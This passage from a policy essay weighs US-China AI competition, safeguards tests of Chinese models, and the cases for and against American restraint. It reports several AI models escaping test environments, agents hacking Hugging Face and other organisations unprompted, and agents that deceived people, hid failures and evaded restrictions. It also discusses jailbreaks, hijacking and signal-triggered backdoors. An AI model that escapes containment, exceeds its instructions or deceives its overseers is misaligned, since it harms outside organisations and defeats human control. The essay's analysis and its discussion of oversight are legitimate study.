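Kimi K3's escape from a test environment in August 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two. Frontier Security, an American research company, was testing K3 in an environment made by UK AISI when it escaped, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, said K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model".

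If Moonshot had trained K3 to refuse every criminal, the model might still have left the environment, and keeping it there might not have stopped it from helping a thief.

American developers look worse on loss of control than on refusals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently reported that their models had escaped from test environments, and those models went on to hack outside organisations. K3 also left its test environment but didn't try to hack anyone outside it. In September Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. The Straits Times reported in October that there was no evidence these agents had independently escaped their operators' control. That is true of K3 only if leaving a test environment doesn't count as an escape.

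These incidents aren't enough to rank the two countries either. A company that runs more agents, or watches them more closely, will find more incidents. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of unsupervised work from companies equally willing to report incidents.

In all of CAISI's safeguards and security tests in the GLM-5.2 report, somebody prompts the model to do harm, so the tests don't show whether it would do harm unprompted. A refusal test would also be unlikely to find the backdoors that NIST lists among CAISI's concerns, since a model could behave normally until it received a particular signal.

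The remedies differ too. Better refusals would protect the public from some malicious users but do little to contain an agent that exceeds its instructions. To contain such an agent, an operator has to limit what it can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it. The developer of a hosted model can do part of this, but for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, it's up to whoever runs the copy.

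## The findings as an argument against American restraint

Opponents of American restraint often mention China, but few prominent ones have cited a test of a Chinese model's safeguards. They usually cite how capable the models are or how fast they are improving. The table lists some of the best-known statements by people who oppose new rules or praise current policy.

| Speaker | Date | Evidence about Chinese models | Conclusion |
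|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | March 2025 | R1's answers to harmful requests, with a link to Cisco's test | shield American developers from state safety laws |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | September 2025 | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, including jailbreaks and hijacking | American AI "dominates" |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser | 17 July 2026 | Kimi K3's rank on a coding leaderboard | don't make developers get approval for releases |
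| David Sacks | late July 2026 | K3's weaker hacking in the British and American assessment | light regulation is working |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | November 2026 | a lack of guardrails, with no test named | keep American laboratories in front |

### Who has cited the tests

Lehane is the only one of the four who plainly used a safeguards test to argue against regulation. He wanted *pre-emption*, in which federal policy overrides state laws. Others may have cited such tests in hearings or lobbying papers during the long fight over state AI laws. Sacks, the administration's best-known voice in that fight, made a different case. When R1 came out, he compared its capabilities with those of OpenAI's o1 and put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. A year later he worried that "1,200 different AI laws in the states"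 could make the United States lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported.

In 2026 the dispute moved to whether the government should hold back the most powerful models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a split over whether national security mattered more than keeping American companies ahead. Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Five weeks later Sacks used K3's success to attack the idea of federal approval for releases, writing that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", as Axios reported. His evidence was mainly a ranking for building web pages, which does not measure safeguards.

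Bessent came closer. On 12 November he said Chinese models were dangerous because "they don't have guardrails on them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). About a week later he told CNBC that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the forefront (Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). Together these statements contain the main parts of an argument against slowing down, but he cited no test to support the claim about guardrails.

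Several members of Congress drew other conclusions. Khanna quoted the finding about K3's safeguards when asking for more government testing, and the Office of Senator Budd cited DeepSeek's vulnerabilities to defend CAISI. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wanted the United States to stay ahead in the race, but his complaint to Lutnick was that American companies relied too much on Chinese models.

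Prominent officials based only one of the three arguments below, the claim that America is winning, on CAISI's reports. The other two are mostly inferences that a reader could draw from the tests, but they are worth examining because they are more interesting.

### The careless rival

1. Chinese developers protect their models less well than American developers do.
2. If the Americans slow down and the Chinese don't, the Chinese will take the lead.
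3. It would be more dangerous for the careless side to lead than for the careful side.
4. So the Americans shouldn't slow down.

The safeguards tests support a weaker claim than the argument depends on. DeepSeek's 2025 models did much worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but GLM-5.2's results were mixed, and Meta's Llama did about as badly as DeepSeek's R1. By this measure, some developers in both countries are careless.

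Refusal rates don't indicate who will lead in AI. Agreeing to help with a bank robbery doesn't make a model better at mathematics, and skipping refusal training saves a developer only the cost of that training. Computing power probably matters far more, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much for AI as China does.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, adopt methods that American companies have proved, and pick up ideas from published research or spies. If the Americans slowed down, there would be less to follow, so the Chinese would probably slow down too. A scholar of international relations makes the same point in Business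 Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

The effect depends on what the Americans slow down. If they keep developing at full speed but hold each new model back for another six months of safety testing, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older than they otherwise would. ChinaTalk expects that in this case the gap between what each side has in its laboratories would hold steady or widen. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

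This is because each further gain in capability takes several times more computing power. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings. If every doubling brought the same gain, American companies could give up half their computing power and still keep three quarters of their lead in capability. This is only a rough guide, since the 16 is based on national totals and no single company can train a model with all of the country's computing power.

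In a worse case, the Americans would work at half speed while the Chinese kept to full speed, and a lead of six and a half months would disappear in 13 months. This is unlikely if Chinese progress depends as heavily on American progress as ChinaTalk says, but theft and smuggled chips could make it more likely. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, has conceded that a slowdown could let China jump ahead.

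It's less obvious what an American lead would achieve. It wouldn't make Chinese models refuse more requests, so if Z.ai released a model that helped criminals break into hospitals, the hospitals would be in trouble whether OpenAI was ahead of Z.ai or behind it. A lead can give defenders better tools and some time to use them, which is roughly Bessent's point and a good reason to worry about a long American pause. But defenders benefit from that time only if attackers can't use the best American models too, so American developers have to keep their safeguards.

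At most, the argument supports keeping pace with China. It doesn't support dropping safeguards, which some opponents of restraint also want. *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that after K3's release Sacks posted that "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness", a complaint about guardrails on American models. He may have been thinking more of politics than of bioweapons. But it is inconsistent to fear Chinese carelessness and also want American developers to remove their protections against serious crime, because then neither country would be careful.

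### Available anyway

1. If an American model refuses a dangerous request, a Chinese open-weight model will answer it.
2. So the refusal doesn't stop anyone who is determined to get an answer.
3. It does stop honest users, who have to give up or go elsewhere.
4. So American developers should refuse much less.

People have made parts of this argument. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. Sacks has argued that restrictions on open models wouldn't stop China from building "the next Kimi" (Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026)). Both were discussing restrictions on models, not refusals of particular requests. Hugging Face's trouble with American models after the attack on its systems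 illustrates the third premise.

Good evidence, some of it from real crimes, shows that Chinese models will answer harmful requests. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a hacking program from China that turns a goal typed in plain language into an attack. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with Claude and GPT as well as Chinese models. But Freedom Bunker reported that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' own machines. The FBI attributed this to their capability, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. CAISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 built exploits when the request didn't mention a crime.

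The FBI's warning also suggests that American refusals stop some people. Attackers could have connected ARTEX to the best American models but more often chose cheaper, weaker ones. Price may explain most of that, but if refusals explain any of it, they made some attacks less capable. Bessent exaggerated when he told CNBC that every AI attack comes from a Chinese model, since Anthropic and Google have both reported hackers using their models, according to Business Standard.

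### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

A model's refusal does more good the longer criminals must wait for an equally capable model that doesn't refuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that wait for hacking. For each open model, the institute looked for an older closed model with about the same results and counted the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test K3.

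| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short tasks | level with Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | network attack | level with Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | network attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |

UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, narrower than in 2025. The true gap may be slightly shorter, because the testers made no special effort to optimise the open models' performance. They also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview by the autumn, so the gap doesn't seem to have widened much.

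DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers, who just asked again. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might compensate for some of V4 Pro's weakness.

Four months can be long enough to fix a serious flaw. In August 2026, researchers using AI found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers worked on a fix for two months and released it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. If criminals had found the same flaws with an equally good model in August, they could have attacked most of the web before a fix was available. The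 flaws did not stay entirely secret, and Amazon caught someone trying to exploit them four days before the announcement.

A fix also does nothing until people install it. *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, by Chang Che, reported that one week after the announcement, Americans had patched over a quarter of their exposed services and the Chinese only 4%. If owners went on patching a quarter of the remaining services every week, fewer than 1% would still be exposed after four months. At 4% a week, about half would be. Both estimates are too low, because the most diligent owners patch first and some never do. Still, a delay of this length helps people a lot if they patch quickly and much less if they don't.

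The delay also recurs with each new generation of models. Once GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks, Opus 4.6's refusals of those tasks lost most of their value. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models, whose refusals could still keep the newest hacking skills from criminals. If American models stopped refusing, criminals would get each new set of skills roughly four to seven months sooner.

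The "available anyway" argument is about half right. American developers gain little by refusing work that a free model already does well, and these refusals annoy defenders like Hugging Face. But refusals that cover their models' newest skills gain time until open models catch up. It would make sense to relax refusals as that happens and to give security researchers special access in the meantime. Some companies already offer such access, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get than those who study defence.

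UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking. A delay might be less useful in biology, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect the public against a new virus.

### America is winning

1. The government's tests show that American models are ahead of Chinese ones.
2. American developers got ahead under light regulation.
3. So light regulation is working, and new rules would put the lead at risk.

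Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as an American victory when he announced them. Sacks added a policy argument in July 2026, writing that the United States would keep winning if it didn't sabotage itself with "unnecessary rules", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

American models were ahead in the tests, but whether their lead is growing depends on the measure. Sacks estimated the lead at three to six months in January 2025 and at six to nine months in June 2026, the latter in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk over roughly the same period. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), notes the Commerce Department's claim that the United States still leads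 but argues that China is closing the gap quickly.

The argument is weakest on causes. A benchmark can show which model is better but not whether light regulation made it so. According to 80,000 Hours, all of the world's most advanced AI companies were already American in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Export controls on chips, which are not light regulation, may also have helped. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus disputes Sacks' use of CAISI's report but not the report itself. He accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that too much regulation is the reason.

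The safeguards results make the argument even more awkward. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's because those companies had worked on refusals, and it's odd to celebrate that result while complaining about guardrails. Sacks could fairly answer that no federal law required that work, but Meta's safeguards for Llama 3.1 were also voluntary, and they were much weaker.

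A large American lead would also make restraint less risky, because a few months of extra testing before a release shouldn't be enough for China to take the lead. The claim that every month counts depends on the lead being small.

The lead also hasn't kept American companies from using Chinese models. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blamed this on the administration's unclear AI policy. Price is a simpler explanation. The Straits Times reported that when Washington considered limits on foreign open models, 179 startups protested that losing access to them would be a "tax on intelligence".

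### The American models that broke out

In a May 2026 interview about the danger from Chinese models, Sacks said, "The real issue is not what the American labs do" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). Two months later OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had breached outside organisations.

Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, argues from such incidents that the race is a bigger danger than China, and links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Hyams, a former head of the jobs site Indeed, is on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI guardrails, so he is not neutral, but the evidence for the incidents doesn't come from him. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that Washington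 and Beijing spent that week in July arguing about whose models people should use, when the more important news was what a model had done.

The breaches make it much harder to call the American developers the careful ones, though they aren't evidence of weak refusals. People who worry about careless developers of very powerful AI worry at least as much about systems nobody can contain as about chatbots that answer criminals' questions.

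One reply is that American developers look worse because they disclose more, while Chinese companies can keep such incidents from the public. That is a good reason not to conclude that Chinese developers are more careful, but it isn't evidence that they are less careful, since hidden incidents can't be counted.

Chinese models may have been too weak to cause the same trouble. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried the Americans. If it isn't yet, Chinese developers will have similar incidents when their models catch up. Xu suggested that they might need to speed up so that they could feel the risks too, which is a very bad lesson to take from the Hugging Face hack.

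By the end of 2026 it was also harder to describe all Chinese developers as careless. Moonshot had filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, and Alibaba had kept its flagship's weights private. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

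None of this shows that Chinese developers would slow down if the Americans did. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* noted that Bessent made no commitment to limit the technology. Trump told CBS that he wasn't against guardrails but didn't want them to leave the United States second to China. Beijing has dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects that the calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back.

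## The findings as an argument for American restraint

People who want American developers to slow down also make arguments about China. In early 2025 Dario Amodei said that a DeepSeek model had no blocks against generating information about bioweapons, and by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down. Others argue that careful companies win customers, that the US government should restrict unsafe Chinese models instead of relaxing its own rules, or that the American and Chinese governments should test models together. The safeguards tests support parts of these arguments but matter least to Amodei's, which is the best known.

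### A lead buys time

In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called a common objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the Americans slowed down, "absolutely correct". He said that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would keep pushing because each advance is worth so much economically and militarily. Americans would then have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination.

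Amodei's solution was a longer lead. If American developers were two years ahead, he said, they could spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. A country can lengthen its lead by working faster or by holding its rival back, but working faster leaves less time for safety, so he preferred export controls on chips. He expected smugglers to get some chips through. DeepSeek probably had about 50,000, and he thought controls could still keep a Chinese company from getting a million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

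An American lead doesn't guarantee more work on safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic could use the extra time to race each other. Amodei answered that American companies, unlike rival countries, all have to obey the same law. His argument therefore depends on the kind of regulation that opponents of restraint say will help China. In a separate statement on American leadership, Amodei rejected that charge and argued that selling chips to China was a far bigger risk than a state law covering only the largest companies. This is consistent with what he told ChinaTalk, provided the law delays developers by less time than the lead gives them.

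By September 2026, Amodei thought it was time to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Neither reason concerns how often Chinese models refuse harmful requests. In 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to find compelling evidence of danger. The attack that helped persuade him involved an American company's agents, and he acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

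He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies could go on training models but would spend more time making them safe.

The essay is much tougher on China than its title suggests. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted that lead to be "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). He also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad.

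Bauschard quotes Amodei's explanation that the party's projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, so this is a claim about behaviour. A high attack success rate would be poor evidence for it, and Amodei cites no test in the quoted passage. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the essay, where the main example of a dangerous failure is OpenAI's.

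### How long the lead is

The measured American lead is much shorter than two years. ChinaTalk reported that Epoch AI, a research group, found Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

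The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that China would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone. IFP thinks distillation closes half of that gap.

The table applies Amodei's proportions to these estimates. He would have spent a quarter of a two-year lead on safety.

| Estimate of the lead | Months | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example in 2025 | 24 | 6 months |
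| IFP, if China couldn't distil American models | 13 | about 3 months |
| ChinaTalk, counting time before release | 9 | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI, by release date | 7 | under 2 months |

Export controls alone probably can't lengthen America's lead to two years. By IFP's figures, each of the four doublings in America's 16-fold advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. Even with no distillation, a 24-month lead would require more than seven doublings, or about 170 times China's computing power. Washington would have to cut China's computing power relative to America's to a tenth of its current level. This is only a rough guide, because it extends IFP's estimate far beyond the data. But in September 2026 President Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, NDTV reported, which would reduce America's advantage.

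Stopping distillation might achieve more. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic's early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skill less well, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

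The short lead is also a problem for Amodei's later plan. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, they can gain seven to nine months on their own. For the rest, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it had less American work to copy.

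In 2025 he wanted to keep three quarters of the lead in reserve, while the 2026 limit would let companies use all of it. Since estimates of the lead differ by several months, a company that tried to use the whole lead could easily fall behind.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he asks what it is supposed to lead in. China could have the better factory robots while America has the better mathematics model, and neither advantage would guarantee victory in a war. He also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the Americans were about to gain a lasting advantage. The most serious objection to Amodei's argument, which safeguards tests can't resolve, is that a longer lead could make China more desperate even as it gives American developers more time.

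### Safeguards sell

Amodei also argues that restraint can bring a company benefits that partly make up for its disadvantages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff, so their competitors copy them. When a recruit chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei would ask them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

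CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, despite Cisco's jailbreak results. This growth is evidence that buyers do not reliably prefer well-protected models. If they did, careful developers would lose nothing to careless ones, Chinese or American.

But a download is free, and many people who tried R1 may never have used it for work. CAISI published its jailbreak and hijacking results in the same report as the download count, so those results can't have deterred anyone in that count. The count shows that one widely reported jailbreak test didn't stop people from trying DeepSeek, but we can't infer from it what customers would do with good information about security.

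The later figures weaken the argument further. Nearly a year after CAISI's report, most of the top ten models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that tests found such models far easier to jailbreak and hijack, but attributes their success largely to price. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.

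*How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, says that a letter from the Trump administration temporarily shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's most protected model, in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 then came out at a sixth of the price and passed Anthropic on OpenRouter. Customers who had lost Fable needed a working model and weren't necessarily choosing weaker safeguards. They would probably also have switched if Anthropic had paused the model voluntarily. ChinaTalk points out, however, that Chinese companies wouldn't gain all the revenue that American companies lost in a slowdown.

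Amodei acknowledges that being careful can hurt a company commercially. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor. By that rough estimate, price, openness, safety and everything else together account for only 10 to 20%.

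Whether customers will pay for safeguards also depends on whom the safeguards protect. A company has good reason to pay for an agent that resists hijacking, but a model's refusals mostly protect other people and can hinder the customer, as Hugging Face found.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well but built exploits freely, which is roughly what one would expect if Z.ai chose its safeguards with customers in mind. One model does not prove this, and Z.ai may have had other reasons. But customers are more likely to reward resistance to hijacking than refusal of dangerous work, so governments have more reason to require refusal.

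Buyers also often lack information about how safe these models are. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major hosting company that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones. It leaves evaluation to the customer, but a small business is unlikely to test an email assistant against 31 hijacking attacks before choosing it.

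### Restrict the unsafe models

In the Just Security article, published in August 2026, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department calls on the government to test Chinese models and publish the results, then write standards, and then restrict models based on the evidence. The plan wouldn't require American developers to slow down, but they would have less reason to lower their standards to match careless competitors if Washington kept those competitors out of the American market.

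The author also claims that CAISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. CAISI's first published evaluation of DeepSeek appeared about eight months after R1 did.

This is one person's account, and the author doesn't say what the testers measured or found. If it's accurate, the government had its own results while the public had only Cisco's fifty requests and Amodei's unsupported claim. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both citing R1 in their requests to the White House. If the tests covered biology, even a short summary might have shown whether Amodei was right. CAISI and UK AISI later published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, so speed evidently wasn't the obstacle to publishing.

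The proposed standards would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can issue them as guidance but can't make them binding. The author expects large customers to demand them first and the government to write them into its contracts later. The same happened with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information, which defence contractors now have to follow. Testing on the necessary scale would cost about $60 million a year.

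The proposal would also impose some restraint on American developers, because their models would have to meet the same standards. A model as easy to jailbreak as Llama 3.1 would presumably fail. The author predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but nobody has set the pass marks yet, and GLM-5.2 might do well on hijacking tests.

The author points to a Commerce Department programme that could be used for the restrictions because it can keep foreign technology out of American networks, and to two ways the government has used it. In 2024 it banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, however good the software was. The government could ban Moonshot for similar reasons without a jailbreak score. In 2025 the department instead wrote a rule for a whole category, cars with Chinese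 or Russian connected technology. A similar rule for AI could use test results to decide which models to restrict and for which uses. The tests would matter much more under a rule like this than under a company ban, and a Chinese developer would also have some reason to improve.

The author opposes an immediate ban because it wouldn't affect copies already downloaded and would look arbitrary without published evidence. The later restrictions wouldn't affect those copies either, so they could protect American customers from a model's weaknesses but not from criminals who ran it themselves. CAISI's hijacking results are therefore a better argument for restrictions than its refusal results, though the latter sound more alarming.

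The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is a much milder restriction. A government can easily enforce a ban on its own devices, and officials who lose access to DeepSeek can use something else. The ban protects officials' data and mailboxes but doesn't protect anyone outside government.

In 2026 the administration considered going much further. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and trade restrictions. By mid-September the administration had imposed neither, according to NDTV, largely because it feared China would cut supplies of the rare earths needed for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, added that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The administration's caution seems to have had little to do with Chinese models' safety scores.

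People who use open models also objected. Besides the startups that complained of a "tax on intelligence", Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that people should use excellent open-source models. In July, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and others signed a letter urging Washington to protect open-weight AI. The opinion piece in Hindustan Times criticized the letter for not specifying which weights were safe to release.

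The users' best argument is that they can run a Chinese model on American computers, inspect it, alter it and send nothing to China. The former official accepts this but replies that a model can still do harm from an American server. CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a topic politically sensitive in China. That could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%. If the effect is real, a company could avoid much of the danger by having people or software check the code, as it should with American models too.

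A restriction would also leave users without a cheap alternative. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. These models would compete on price, the main reason people choose Chinese models. Releasing the American models would also put more capable weights into circulation, so the testers would have to assess what a model could do with its refusals removed.

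### Shared tests for a shared danger

Weak safeguards endanger China too. A criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 can attack a company in Shanghai as easily as one in Boston, and perhaps more easily, since Chinese organisations were much slower to install the PHP fix. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the same point about biological weapons, which would threaten people whichever side their government was on. If both countries are in danger, both would benefit from knowing which models are most dangerous.

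Some Chinese policy is consistent with this. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might decide that the most capable models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. By November, Alibaba had kept the weights of its flagship model private. The Commerce Ministry's proposed export ban differs somewhat from what Witzke described, because it would leave Chinese criminals free to use the tools.

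The two governments already had a channel for discussing the problem. They held their first AI dialogue in 2024, and when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in his November essay. China Daily, a state newspaper, had supported the planned talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable.

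A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. The exchange of pre-release testing methods that Bessent said he expected would be more useful for safeguards. It would still fall short of a shared test, because each government could use the other's methods in private and publish nothing.

Neither side has much reason to trust the other's tests. After Lutnick's announcement of the DeepSeek results, a Chinese developer that helped CAISI could reasonably expect to appear in a press release about American dominance. If Washington also adopted the Just Security proposal, the developer could lose its American customers over a bad score, so it would have even less reason to cooperate. China's tests are also hard to trust, since most of the results CAICT publishes don't name the model.

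Amodei's attempt to combine cooperation with containment has made the suspicion worse. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's help controlling the pace of AI while trying to deny China chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both commentators make fair points. *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that a scheme that excludes much of the world will have trouble with verification and legitimacy.

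Open weights make some of this easier. If CAISI and a Chinese institute download the same copy of GLM-5.2, run the same requests with the same settings and get different scores, anyone else can repeat the test and find out who is right. The two institutions could begin with public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, which would give away no secrets, and leave biology until later. They could also test gpt-oss, so that both countries had a model tested.

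Closed models are harder to test. Chinese testers can reach Claude only through a service that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic restricts sales to companies under Chinese control. Concordia AI still includes Anthropic's models in its monitoring, but it can't run the weights itself or switch off the filters. Until American companies allow more access, shared tests will provide more information about Chinese models than American ones, and the Chinese government will probably notice this imbalance.

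In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing technology to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other. They also want a longer American lead, partly because it would strengthen Washington in negotiations, so they have the same problem as Amodei. In 2025 Amodei was fairly sceptical about cooperation. He thought agreements with China might make things 10% safer, and that this would be worth taking.

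### Why one developer's restraint may not be enough

After the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to slow down automated AI research. In the letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they note that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found considerable disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic.

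Chinese developers feel the same pressure. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged the work, other companies' models would keep developing anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded, in Zhang's translation (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

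Open-weight models make the problem harder because one release is enough to put a dangerous skill within everyone's reach. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that gives competent help with a bioweapon, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the weights private. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. If even one releases its weights, the only safeguards on that model are its developer's, and users can remove them.

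This is why some safety advocates want binding rules for everyone. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argued that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. He was writing about an American bill, which couldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing weights in Beijing, so a complete solution would also need China's agreement.

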